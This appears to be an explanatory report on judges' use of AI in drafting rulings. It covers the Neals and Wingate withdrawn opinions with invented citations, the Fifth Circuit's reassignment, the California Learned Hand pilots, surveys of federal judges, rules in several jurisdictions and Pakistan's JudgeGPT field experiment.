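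A judge can decide a case without reading the draft opinion that announces the decision. In ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*, Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge in New York, describes how judges commonly work with law clerks. The judge discusses the issues with the clerk so that the clerk knows how the judge wants to rule. The clerk then writes a first draft, which the judge reviews carefully and often edits extensively. Neals and Wingate may have discussed the issues with their clerks but not reviewed the drafts. If so, they would have decided the cases themselves rather than leaving the decisions to AI, but the parties would still have received reasons that no judge had checked.

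The dates raise some doubt about Neals's account. His opinion was on the docket for 22 days before Lichtman's letter, and if his chambers was still reviewing a draft during that time, it is odd that nobody noticed the case already had a published decision. The staff may have lost track of it in a busy office, or they may have thought the opinion was finished. In Neals's favour, an unnamed source had told Reuters much the same story about a temporary assistant and a premature release before Grassley asked any questions. Neals therefore did not make it up for the Senate, though the source may only have been repeating what the chambers believed.

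Wingate's corrected order also cited a case that does not exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court. Mississippi Today searched for the case in July 2025 and reported the problem.

An early draft posted by mistake can explain Wingate's first order but not the second. He signed the replacement on the day the state complained, when he had good reason to distrust the text. Either he also issued the replacement without the usual review, or the reviewers missed a citation to a case that a reporter could not find.

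One likely explanation is that chambers corrected only the errors the state had listed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* summarises the state's complaints as wrong parties, misquotations of the law, unsupported facts and unknown individuals, with no mention of a false case. Rollo, the Delaware lawyer, made a similar mistake when he corrected his brief. Wingate also did not mention *Cousins* in his October letter, about three months after the newspaper had raised it.

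### What the judges changed

Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review every draft before it reaches him. His staff also print every cited case from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and attach them to the final draft. Neals said he had strengthened his system of review in addition to the written ban, but he gave no details.

These measures don't fit the explanation very well. If drafts reached the docket without review, adding another review won't help, because a draft can skip that one too. The obvious remedy is a control on release, such as having the court's filing staff refuse to docket an opinion until the judge personally confirms that it is final. Neither judge described such a control.

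Wingate's printing rule is still a good one. It would have caught *Cousins*, because a case that doesn't exist can't be printed. It also gives the judge copies of the real decisions, which makes quotations from them easier to check. But it would not have caught the false plaintiffs, witnesses and quotations from the law, which made up most of the errors in his first order. To catch those, someone has to compare the draft with the case file and the statute.

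Neals's written ban may not achieve much, since the intern had already ignored an oral ban and a strict school rule. It may even encourage people to hide their use of AI, and a reviewer who doesn't know that a draft came from ChatGPT has less reason to be suspicious. It is also hard to define what the ban covers. Neals noted that ordinary research tools now have AI built in, including the one his clerks use to check citations. But a ban is easy to explain to an intern who is there for a few weeks, and putting it in writing leaves less room for misunderstanding.

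Some judges and law professors thought he had drawn the wrong lesson and that courts would gain more by embracing the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). A commentator in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* expected some judges to add the necessary checks, but not those who leave much of their work to clerks.

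### The Fifth Circuit's decision

Wingate then granted a preliminary injunction blocking House Bill 1193 while the lawsuit continued, and the state appealed. At the hearing in New Orleans on 31 August 2026, the state also asked for a different trial judge (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). One of the appeal judges asked whether the court could be sure that made-up citations had not influenced the decision (Law360, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*).

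The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 22 October 2026 in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* (No. 25-60496) and told the district's chief judge to reassign the case "for all further proceedings". Judge Jerry Smith, in an opinion that Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined, called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and accused Wingate of issuing "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". He also wrote that the court was lucky to have seen the original restraining order. It had a copy only because the state had attached one to a later motion.

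The Fifth Circuit describes its power to take a case away from a judge as extraordinary. It has two tests for using this power, and the panel found that Wingate's conduct met both, Arrington reports. The panel did not sanction him. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional, but it spent ten pages telling the next judge how to read the law and which precedents to apply. The state can enforce the law unless the new judge blocks it again or the full Fifth Circuit rehears the appeal and changes the result.

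It is hard to tell how much the AI errors contributed to this outcome. The fabrications that Robinson lists were in the restraining order and its replacement, but the state appealed the later injunction. The panel also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court decisions, so the plaintiffs might have lost the injunction even if nobody in his chambers had used Perplexity. The errors matter more to the change of judge, because they gave the panel a reason to doubt how he would handle the rest of the case.

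Smith went further, writing that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. The false entries are weak evidence of an agenda, because careless use of a language model would explain them. Some, such as the cancelled programmes, helped the plaintiffs, but naming the wrong parties helped nobody. Smith may have had better grounds for the accusation in Wingate's reading of the precedents, which a judge can get wrong without AI.

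Judge Catharina Haynes, the third member of the panel, wrote a three-sentence concurrence. She joined only the opinion's final paragraph, which cancels the injunction, returns the case to the lower court and orders the change of judge, so she did not endorse Smith's language or his instructions to the next judge. She added a concern that the law should not stop teachers from teaching students not to discriminate, as set out in Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. All three judges agreed that Wingate should not keep the case.

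### How lawyers and judges fared

The Fifth Circuit removed Wingate from the case, as Manasco had removed the three Butler Snow lawyers from theirs in Alabama. Manasco also referred the lawyers to the state bar and made them notify the people involved in their other cases. Wingate keeps his other cases and his salary, and the parties in those cases will hear about the decision only if they follow the news. Neither Neals nor Grassley mentioned any formal consequence for Neals.

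The parties also bore the consequences of the judges' errors. When a lawyer files a false citation, the court can make that lawyer pay for the time the other side spent exposing it, but nobody reimbursed CorMedix or Mississippi for finding the errors in the judges' orders. The plaintiffs in Mississippi lost a judge who had ruled for them, although none of the reported fabrications came from their lawyers.

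Courts have been lenient with lawyers who disclose an error quickly and hard on those who make excuses. By that standard Neals did fairly well, since he withdrew the opinion within a day of Lichtman's letter, but he did not publicly explain the cause for three months. Wingate did worse, because he treated invented witnesses as a clerical matter that needed no further explanation. A lawyer who told a judge the same thing could expect a heavier penalty. Wingate also said the errors did not affect the result, but Manasco rejected a similar argument from Butler Snow, that its legal propositions were correct anyway.

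Butler Snow had outsiders check its lawyers' other filings, but neither Neals nor Wingate mentioned checking earlier orders that the same intern or clerk had worked on. Of the differences between the judges and the firm, this lack of an audit would be the most useful to remove. If Wingate's clerk had used Perplexity before, those drafts may have gone through the normal review, and an audit would show whether that review works.

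Both judges said they had taken appropriate action over the staff member's conduct, but neither said what it was. The intern and the clerk may therefore have suffered the only personal penalties in the two cases. Some penalty was fair for the intern, who broke two rules. But the parties could not choose or question these assistants, and in Scheindlin's view "the judge is responsible for the final opinion". Wingate accepted this, writing that it was his job to ensure the truth of every case he cited.

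### Why a litigant can't sue the judge

Judicial immunity protects a judge even if she let AI make the whole decision, according to an August 2026 ruling that Reason reports. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a man sued a Nevada state judge who had ruled in his case, claiming that she had relied wholly on AI, "without any discretionary human thought". Judges are immune from civil liability for their judicial acts. He argued that a ruling made without human thought was not a judicial act, and that she had acted without any jurisdiction by delegating all her decision-making.

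Judge Gloria Navarro, of the federal court in Nevada, dismissed the suit. Courts decide whether an act is judicial by asking whether it is a normal judicial function, whether it took place in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in her official capacity. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, and the dispute was about the man's own case. The man also cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction. Navarro did not decide whether the state judge had used AI, because the suit failed either way.

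The usual reason for immunity is that nearly every case leaves someone disappointed, and if losing parties could sue for damages, judges would spend their time defending themselves and might favour whichever side was more likely to sue. Immunity applies even to a judge who acted maliciously, because otherwise any losing party could get past it by alleging malice.

The man had a reasonable reply, that immunity exists to protect a judge's independent judgment and she had not exercised any. But a court could check this only by questioning the judge and her staff about how they reached the decision. Anyone can allege that a judge used AI, so an exception for AI would expose judges to most of the lawsuits that immunity is supposed to prevent. Immunity makes sense as long as there are other ways to correct a judge who does not do the work.

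### Appeal, discipline and Congress

Immunity doesn't stop a litigant from raising a judge's use of AI on appeal or in a disciplinary complaint, as Volokh pointed out in Reason. But litigants often have to wait to appeal. Neals had to withdraw a refusal to dismiss a lawsuit, and Wingate a temporary restraining order, and a party generally can't appeal either kind of ruling immediately. If Neals hadn't withdrawn his opinion, CorMedix would probably have had to keep defending the suit for months or years before an appeals court reviewed the opinion.

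A letter or motion to the same judge worked much faster. The commentator in The Volokh Conspiracy advises litigants to check every unfavourable decision for invented material, because checking costs less than an appeal. This is sensible, though it leaves the losing side to do a job that chambers should have done. It also takes some courage to tell a judge that he has signed an order containing invented material when he will be ruling on the rest of your case. Lichtman's assurance that CorMedix was not seeking reconsideration may have been partly meant to make the letter easier to receive.

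Discipline is better suited to carelessness, because it can punish the judge without reopening the case. Bruce Green, who teaches legal ethics at Fordham, told Bloomberg Law that judges can face sanctions for the same sort of errors as lawyers, since their ethics rules require competence and diligence. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge, but it can't simply attack the ruling, so it would have to address how the judge produced it. Other judges review the complaint and can reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning him new cases. Only Congress can remove a federal judge, by impeachment.

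In letters of 6 October 2025, Senator Grassley asked whether the judges or their staff had used generative AI or put non-public case information into it, and he asked them to restore the original orders. Both judges answered his questions within about two weeks, whereas Mississippi's attorney general had failed to get an explanation from Wingate in August. Both said that no confidential information had gone into the tools, and neither restored his order.

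Grassley praised the judges for admitting their mistakes and said the courts needed permanent rules on AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The courts had issued only interim guidance by then. Inquiries like this can't become routine, because senators learn about bad orders from the press and judges would have good reason to object if politicians regularly questioned them about rulings on subjects as contested as diversity programmes. Grassley mostly avoided that problem by asking how the judges had produced the orders, not whether the rulings were right.

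There is no reliable count of such orders. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Senator Grassley that it did not systematically track incidents involving AI nationally. A commentator in The Volokh Conspiracy took this to mean that it keeps no statistics on withdrawn opinions. The passage is about judges who act on suspect filings, but the agency gave no figure for withdrawn opinions either. Both known cases came to light because the losing side was represented by a state attorney general's office or a large law firm, which had the staff to check what the judge had written. A losing party without a lawyer would be much less likely to catch a false case.

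## Court pilots of AI drafting and the rules on what a judge must review

Neals did not know that his intern was using ChatGPT. In California, the Los Angeles and Riverside courts have bought an AI tool to help with research and drafting. A court that adopts a tool deliberately can decide in advance which cases to use it for, who will check its drafts and what to tell the parties about it. The two California courts have partly decided which cases to include, but they have said little publicly about checking or disclosure.

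### Learned Hand in Los Angeles and Riverside

The tool, Learned Hand, is named after the American judge and combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In May 2026, Mihalovich and Johnson described both pilots in *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk*, drawing partly on contracts and emails.

| | Los Angeles | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Price | About $314,000 | $10,000 |
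| Users | Six civil judges and their research attorneys | Seven civil and probate attorneys who work for the court |
| Main tasks | Research, summaries of motions, help with draft tentative rulings | Research memos for judges |

A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that a California judge gives the parties before a hearing. If no party contests it, it usually becomes final. The losing side therefore has a chance to find an invented case before the ruling takes effect, and CorMedix and Mississippi did not have that chance. It helps much less when the losing side has no lawyer.

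The software can summarize hundreds of pages of filings and draws on samples of the judge's own writing, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). Imitating the judge's style saves editing, but it also gives her fewer reasons to stop and check a sentence, as she might when she stumbles over an unfamiliar phrase in a clerk's draft.

The AI Era's *Los Angeles County Civil Court Judges Begin Using AI Tool* (2026) reports that a judge must review, edit and formally adopt each draft before it binds anyone. Briefly's *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* quotes the court's chief spokesman as saying the tool "does not supplant the judicial officer's independent role". Neither statement explains what a review involves, so a judge could satisfy both by changing a few words in a draft without opening the cases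 it cites.

It is also unclear whether the Los Angeles court has used the tool on live cases. Its executive officer, David Slayton, told Mihalovich and Johnson that judges and attorneys were using it to help draft tentative rulings. A spokesperson told them that the court had tested it on motions already decided. The contract also allows testing on live motions. Both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs knew the tool was being tested on their cases.

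Testing on decided motions is a sensible start, because nobody is harmed if the tool gets one wrong. It can show how often the tool reaches the same result as the judge. But it can't show whether a busy judge would catch a mistake, because the judge who checks the draft can already look up the answer. To test that, judges would have to review drafts for motions they had not seen, some with planted errors.

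The Los Angeles pilot began in February 2026 and is due to run until early 2027, according to The AI Era. In May the court said it was "several months, if not years, away" from adopting such a tool, even if the tests went well. Learned Hand had not yet published the results of its own tests for accuracy and bias, and Riverside had set no criteria for expanding its pilot. Michigan's Supreme Court began using Learned Hand in 2025, according to an editor's note to *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* (McCormack, 2026).

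### Objections from inside the courts

The strongest objections concern criminal cases. The Los Angeles contract includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate divisions, and it allows the court to use the tool on motions to exclude evidence and on requests from convicted people for another hearing. Some judges learned of the contract at a lunch in March 2026, where two colleagues who lead the criminal branch said the tool might one day assist with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act. That law lets people challenge a conviction or sentence they believe resulted from racial bias. The tool could draft a tentative decision on whether a petition should go further.

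One judge, who spoke anonymously because of judicial conduct rules, called the idea "outrageous" and feared that courts would treat the AI's draft as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis". The experiments by Agudo and colleagues partly support that fear. A second judge said they would not use the tool even to summarise such a petition. Slayton and Shlomo Klapper, Learned Hand's chief executive, denied that the court planned anything of this kind, although a spokesperson confirmed that the contract permits it.

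Using AI drafts would be particularly risky for these petitions. Prisoners file them directly, and a court appoints a lawyer only if the petition has merit. The court would use the tool to help decide whether it does, when there may be nobody on the prisoner's side to notice if a summary leaves out the main point.

Emails between Klapper and the Riverside court show how the work might spread. Klapper proposed to start with a common civil motion and "then expand quickly once we earn our stripes". A court executive later listed the motions that staff found most laborious. For criminal cases, the court proposed "things with the largest paper records", such as challenges to death sentences. A tool that summarises documents saves the most time on a huge file, but a judge is also least able to compare the summary with a file of that size. A court that chooses tasks by the hours they save will therefore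 tend to choose the ones that are hardest to check.

Other people in the system are more willing to experiment. Samantha Jessner, a judge who chairs the court's technology committee, said courts have a duty to explore whether AI has a place in their work, though she too had only recently learned that the tool might be used beyond civil cases. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, would accept AI for routine and repetitive tasks but not for analysing a case. Klapper argues that people can test a machine for bias in a way they can't test a judge. He has a point: a researcher can run the same petition through a model a thousand times, changing only the petitioner's race. His argument will be more convincing once his company publishes its results.

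### What federal judges report about their own use

The pilots involve only a handful of judges. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a broader group for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025, they emailed a short survey to a random sample of 502 judges from 1,738 federal judges and received 112 replies.

About 62% of the judges who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. The most common tool was Westlaw's AI research feature, which 38% had used, followed by ChatGPT at 29%. Thirty per cent used AI for legal research. Very few used it to write rulings. Of 110 judges, two said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, three to edit them, and two to make decisions.

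| Policy for people working in chambers | Share of 108 judges |
|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% |
| Permitted | 25.9% |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6% |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% |
| No official policy | 24.1% |

The rest had nobody working in their chambers. The categories are more alike than they look. One judge who encourages AI has a firm policy against using it to generate orders or opinions, while one who formally prohibits it lets clerks use it for research in Westlaw. Many judges on both sides seem to accept AI for research but not for drafting. One who permits AI said, "we make the decision. We write the opinions."

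Training is more uneven than the policies. About 39% of the judges remembered court administrators offering any, and 29% had attended it. Several judges did not know whether their staff used AI. One described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version, in which ten of the 11 cases cited were fake. Another had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified, much like the unknown witnesses in Wingate's order.

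The low response rate limits what we can conclude from these figures. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but that covers only chance in sampling, not the possibility that the 390 judges who didn't reply differ from those who did. If none of those 390 had ever used AI, the true share in the sample would be 14% instead of 62%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Both extremes are implausible, but if the judges who didn't reply were half as likely to have used AI as those who did, the share would be about 38%, and the claim that most federal judges have used AI would be false.

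The results could be biased in either direction. Judges interested in AI may have been keener to answer, while those who used it quietly had good reason not to, since the survey went out about six weeks after the Senate published the letters from Neals and Wingate. Fifteen judges also contradicted themselves, reporting that they used particular AI tools and then, two questions later, ticking "I don't use AI in my work". The figures for drafting are the weakest, because they rest on two or three people and because judges may not know what their clerks do. The survey, now a year old, is good evidence that federal judges had no common practice at the end of 2025, but it does little to show that AI drafting was rare.

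Some federal judges draft with AI. Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in San Diego, uses it for initial drafts of orders, Bloomberg Government reports. Xavier Rodriguez, a Texas judge who co-wrote the survey, wrote a 130-page ruling in the usual way. After releasing it, he had an AI tool draft the findings of fact from public filings as an experiment. He estimated that a checked AI draft could have cut the parties' wait from ten months to two. But Rodriguez checked that draft after months of work on the case. A judge who started from the AI draft would know the evidence much less well, and would need longer to check the draft or would miss more errors.

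### What the rules ask of a judge

The federal courts issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025 but declined to release the text, so its contents are known mainly from letters to Senator Grassley. According to the Administrative Office's letter, the guidance warns against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, and it recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces. It also makes judges accountable for all work they do with AI. Neals wrote that the guidance allows judges to use and experiment with the tools. Because the text isn't public, a litigant can't easily complain that a judge ignored it.

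Permanent federal rules on AI don't look imminent. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that a separate effort to write AI rules for litigation has stalled over the burden on lawyers and how to define AI, and that officials are close to shelving it.

California has been more open. Under rule 10.430 of its Rules of Court, which took effect in September 2025, a court that allows generative AI must adopt a policy on it. The policy must require reasonable steps to verify that AI material is accurate and to correct anything false. The rule covers court staff and the administrative work of judges. A companion standard gives judges similar advice on deciding cases, the work that matters most to litigants, but it is only a recommendation.

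The judiciary of England and Wales published guidance on AI for judges in December 2023 and has since revised it. Under the guidance, judges are personally responsible for anything issued in their name and should check AI output before relying on it. The guidance describes summarising as potentially useful but advises against using AI for legal research and analysis. The government seems more ambitious, and in June 2026 it announced AI assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, to reduce record backlogs, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026). Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the trial will include legal research as well as analysis of case material. A tool built for courts may well be safer than the public chatbots that the guidance was mainly written for, but someone will have to reconcile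 the trial with the guidance.

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the user. Its Annex III lists as high-risk any AI meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. A tool that drafts tentative rulings would clearly fit that description, but one that only removes names from judgments would not. A supplier might argue that a tool that writes research memos is exempt because it performs only a preparatory task.

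Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Courts using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The lesson on automation bias did little to help Skitka's students, which suggests that awareness has only a modest effect.

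As originally passed, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. Under amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, they would start by 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

| Rules | What they ask about AI output | What the parties must be told |
|---|---|---|
| US federal interim guidance | Verify it independently; don't delegate decisions | No publicly known duty |
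| California rule and standard | Take reasonable steps to verify and correct it | Only if the whole document is AI output |
| England and Wales guidance | Check it and take personal responsibility | No general duty to describe preparatory work |
| EU AI Act | Have trained people oversee the system, with power to override it | Individuals must learn that a high-risk system helped decide about them |

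As published, none of these rules expressly requires a judge to read the whole draft. The federal guidance comes closest, because nobody can verify all of a text without reading it. A California judge could argue that having a research attorney check the draft was a reasonable step.

California's rule, which the Los Angeles and Riverside policies follow, requires disclosure only when AI wrote the entire document. The judges who most need scrutiny, those who would sign an AI draft unchanged, can therefore avoid it by editing one sentence. The EU's rule is better because it depends on whether the system helped with the decision, not on how much of its text remains.

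Courts have some reason to resist wider disclosure. They don't tell litigants which clerk wrote a draft, and a notice on every ruling would soon become as uninformative as the notices Texas requires on briefs. But a notice on tentative rulings alone would achieve most of the benefit, because a party who knows that AI drafted a tentative ruling has a reason to check its citations before the hearing, when an error is still easy to fix.

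Some judges prefer rules for using AI to bans. Three judges discussed AI in chambers at a November 2026 conference run by Everlaw, which sells legal software. The company's account, *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026), concludes that practical guardrails work better than blanket prohibitions. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) calls for a secure test environment controlled by the judiciary, where judges could learn what a model gets wrong without relying on the vendor's tests or testing it in real cases.

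### Is an AI draft any different from a clerk's?

Frank Pasquale, a law professor, argues that judges have a non-delegable duty to think. Few people would disagree, and this duty doesn't rule out the California pilots, since a judge can read an AI draft and think hard about it. People disagree about whether judges who start from a finished draft will think hard about it.

Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, argues that the worry is misplaced because every objection to AI drafts applies equally to law clerks, who have written drafts for judges for over a century without anyone calling it an abdication. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, makes a similar point about writing in general. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig*, he says that important people have always had staff to write for them, and asks why ordinary people should feel ashamed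 of using AI. His argument is about fairness to people without staff and doesn't address a judge's duty to the parties.

The comparison with clerks is a good answer to anyone who thinks judges must write their own opinions, but it offers less reassurance about checking. A clerk has usually read the file, has discussed the result with the judge and can explain why a case is in the draft. Judges also learn a clerk's weaknesses over a year or two. A model can produce a draft before the judge has thought about the case, and its mistakes may change with the next software update. Judges don't catch everything in clerks' drafts either. One of the judges surveyed by Jaitley and colleagues worried about glossing over nuances when editing other people's work, and thought AI would multiply the risk.

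McCormack's other argument is about delay. She describes people whose motions have waited 14 months or two years because no judge has had time to read them, and she cites a Gallup poll in which only 35% of Americans had confidence in their courts. Delay does damage, and a faster court might be worth an occasional error. But she also writes, "These people need their judge to read their motion," and a tool that summarises the motion and drafts the ruling makes it easier for the judge to skip reading it. McCormack expects faster courts to attract more cases. If each judge then has more drafts to approve, there will be less time for each one, as there was for the affidavit signers at Wells Fargo.

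A related claim is that AI might add no more errors than overworked courts already make. A contribution to Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* suggests letting parties consent to an AI ruling, with a right of appeal to a human judge. That is a fair way to experiment because nobody has to take part. The claim is untested. A test would need to compare errors in rulings that judges wrote with errors in AI-drafted rulings that judges approved, on the same kind of case and under the same workload.

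Errors by judges may also do more damage than errors by lawyers. Schlegel, in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem*, argues that the harm from a lawyer's mistake usually ends with the case, while a judge's ruling can become precedent. That overstates the effect of trial court rulings, which don't bind other judges, but lawyers still cite them, as the shareholders' lawyers did with Neals's withdrawn opinion.

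### A model that followed precedent

Even if the tool made no factual mistakes, its drafts could still be poor judging. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested the quality of AI judging by repeating an earlier study of 31 US federal judges, with OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of the judges.

The judges in the original study decided an appeal by a military chief convicted of helping an allied army commit war crimes. Some received a precedent requiring proof that his help was "specifically directed" at the crimes, which favoured reversing the conviction. Others received a precedent without that requirement, which favoured upholding it. The researchers also varied the defendant's attitude, which was legally irrelevant. In one version he regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, and in the other he showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal.

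The judges tended to discount the precedent and favour the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had done in a follow-up study. Tests with many other models largely confirmed the result. The 31 judges were split across four versions of the case, with only about eight in each, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Posner and Saran do not conclude that the model was the better judge. They note that it behaved like students, whom most people would consider unqualified for the job, and that whether it judged better depends on old disputes about what judges are for. Kieffaber (2026) is much less hesitant, arguing in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* that anyone who believes judges should simply apply the text of the law ought to welcome machine judges.

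It is hard to defend the human judges for being swayed by sympathy, since a defendant shouldn't lose an appeal for being unpleasant. Their treatment of precedent is easier to defend, because an appeal court often has some freedom to depart from an earlier decision it thinks wrong. If models tend to apply precedent mechanically, judges who rely on their drafts may gradually do the same. Checking the citations wouldn't reveal the change, because they would all be correct.

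Other experiments test narrower skills. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%. Because the hidden term is known, each prediction can be checked, which answers the objection by Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, that no experiment can show whether a model has found the correct legal meaning. They also argue that models are not yet fit for judicial chambers.

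But the models' accuracy fell to about 60% when the parties had agreed on something unusual, and unusual deals may be more common among the contracts that end up in court. A judge also has to fill gaps where the parties never agreed on anything, and the objection still holds in those cases. Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts treat a model's prediction as evidence that both sides can contest. That is much safer than putting the prediction in a draft order without telling the parties.

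Nathalie Smuha argues that a good judge needs some inherently human virtues as well as legal knowledge, according to the summary of her article in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026). A related argument in Slaw is that AI-written judgments would narrow the variety of voices through which the common law develops. Both are better arguments against letting a model decide cases than against letting it draft. Todd Smith, John Howard and Ralph Edezhath take a more practical approach, described in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and propose a way to identify which parts of a court's work can use AI without violating due process.

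### Deciding, giving reasons and writing

A judge who issues a ruling decides who wins, gives reasons and puts them into words. The duty to read is different for each.

To decide a case, a judge must know the parties' arguments and the evidence that matters, but need not have read a draft ruling. Judges often announce a decision in court and leave the written order for later. An AI summary is therefore more dangerous than an AI draft for this part of the job. If a summary omits the losing party's best argument and the tool drafts the ruling from the same material, the ruling may omit it too, and the judge could read every word of the draft without finding an inconsistency.

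Judges can protect themselves by reading what the parties wrote. The papers on a motion may run to hundreds of pages, but most of those are usually exhibits. California normally limits the briefs on an ordinary civil motion to 40 pages in total, 15 for each side and ten for the reply. A judge can read the briefs herself and use AI to find passages in the exhibits.

A judge can delegate all of the writing, and a model's choice of words does not by itself make a ruling defective. The appeal courts in *Anderson*, *Cojocaru* and *Crinion* all upheld at least part of a judgment that borrowed heavily from a party's text, and a neutral drafter is less worrying than a party's lawyer.

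A judge has to read every word of a decision because it gives her reasons as well as the result. By signing it, she tells the losing party that the reasons are hers, and an appeal court will defer to the findings of fact as if she had weighed each one. Even if she settled the result with her clerk beforehand, she can't adopt a reason she hasn't seen.

Someone also has to check the draft against the cited decisions and the record, but the judge can leave that to a clerk. A judge who asks for printouts of the cases, as Wingate now does, can see whether the clerk did the check.

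Sensible exceptions include standard forms, which a judge who has approved them once need not reread each time, and unopposed orders giving someone another week, which hardly need reasons. Reading a contested ruling takes little time compared with the hours that AI may have saved in writing it. Ten pages contain perhaps 3,000 words, which take about 12 minutes to read.

The main difficulty is the number of cases. One federal judge told Jaitley and colleagues that she had 3,500 to 5,500 cases at a time and was unlikely to notice a fake citation unless the opposing lawyer did. If each case had one ruling that took 12 minutes to read, reading them all would take 700 to 1,100 hours. Many of those cases probably never need a reasoned ruling, but a judge with that caseload will sometimes have to choose between issuing long reasons and reading what she issues.

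Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicts that AI will make opinions easier to produce and more widely available, but often less deliberative. It would be good for more litigants to get an explanation, since trial judges decide many motions with little or none. But an explanation is worth having only if it reports the judge's actual reasoning. A judge with three minutes for a motion would do better to sign two paragraphs she has read than ten pages she hasn't, though AI makes the ten pages more tempting.

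## Two court AI tools that were tested, in Pakistan and California

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. An average Pakistani trial judge decides about 115 cases a month. Starting in 2024, a field experiment gave many of these judges an AI assistant for research and drafting. In California, researchers built a tool to check what debt collectors file when the person they are suing doesn't respond. Both teams published results in mid-2026.

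### How the Pakistani experiment worked

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash developed JudgeGPT with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy and describe it in *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026). It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches a library of about 128,000 judicial opinions and 943 statutes. For each question, the software finds the ten passages that best match its search terms and passes them to the model, which writes an answer with footnotes the judge can click to open the sources. Drawing on real opinions should make invented cases rarer.

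About half of Pakistan's trial judges volunteered, 1,559 in all, from 118 district courts. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups.

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in a judge's work |
| Access only | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

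This design separates the effect of having the tool from the effect of learning to use it. The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures with assignments, and judges were repeatedly told to check answers against the sources. The researchers measured the results using surveys, JudgeGPT's logs, official figures on cases and appeals, and about 4,000 opinions submitted by the judges.

### What the training changed

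Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts. Judges given access without that training had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. The number of monthly users later fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 of 1,531 account holders by May 2026.

The training also changed how judges used JudgeGPT. Compared with the access-only group, trained judges used it more to improve their own text and summarise documents, and asked it fewer open legal questions. The course had warned that such questions were especially likely to produce invented answers.

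A judge who asks whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit may not know the answer, so she has to check the model's answer against another source. If she pastes in her own paragraph and asks for better grammar, she already knows what it should say and can see whether the meaning has changed. Summaries fall in between, because she has the original but must read it to notice an omission. Lessons and warnings helped students in the flight simulator only a little. This course may have helped more because it moved judges towards tasks where mistakes are easier to see, instead of relying on them to be more watchful.

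Open questions still made up about 40% of the average judge's conversations. In about another fifth, the judge gave the model the facts and little other guidance, and asked it to decide a case, supply the reasoning or write a ruling. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a family business and asked what should happen to the case. That judge may have rejected the answer, or wanted it only as a second opinion. But these requests fit poorly with Mehmood and colleagues' conclusion that judges did not appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker.

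### How many more cases did the courts resolve?

District courts with more trained judges resolved more cases in 2024. In the median district, about a fifth of the judges had received the training. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that this added 1,848 resolved cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Their standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1,600 to 2,100.

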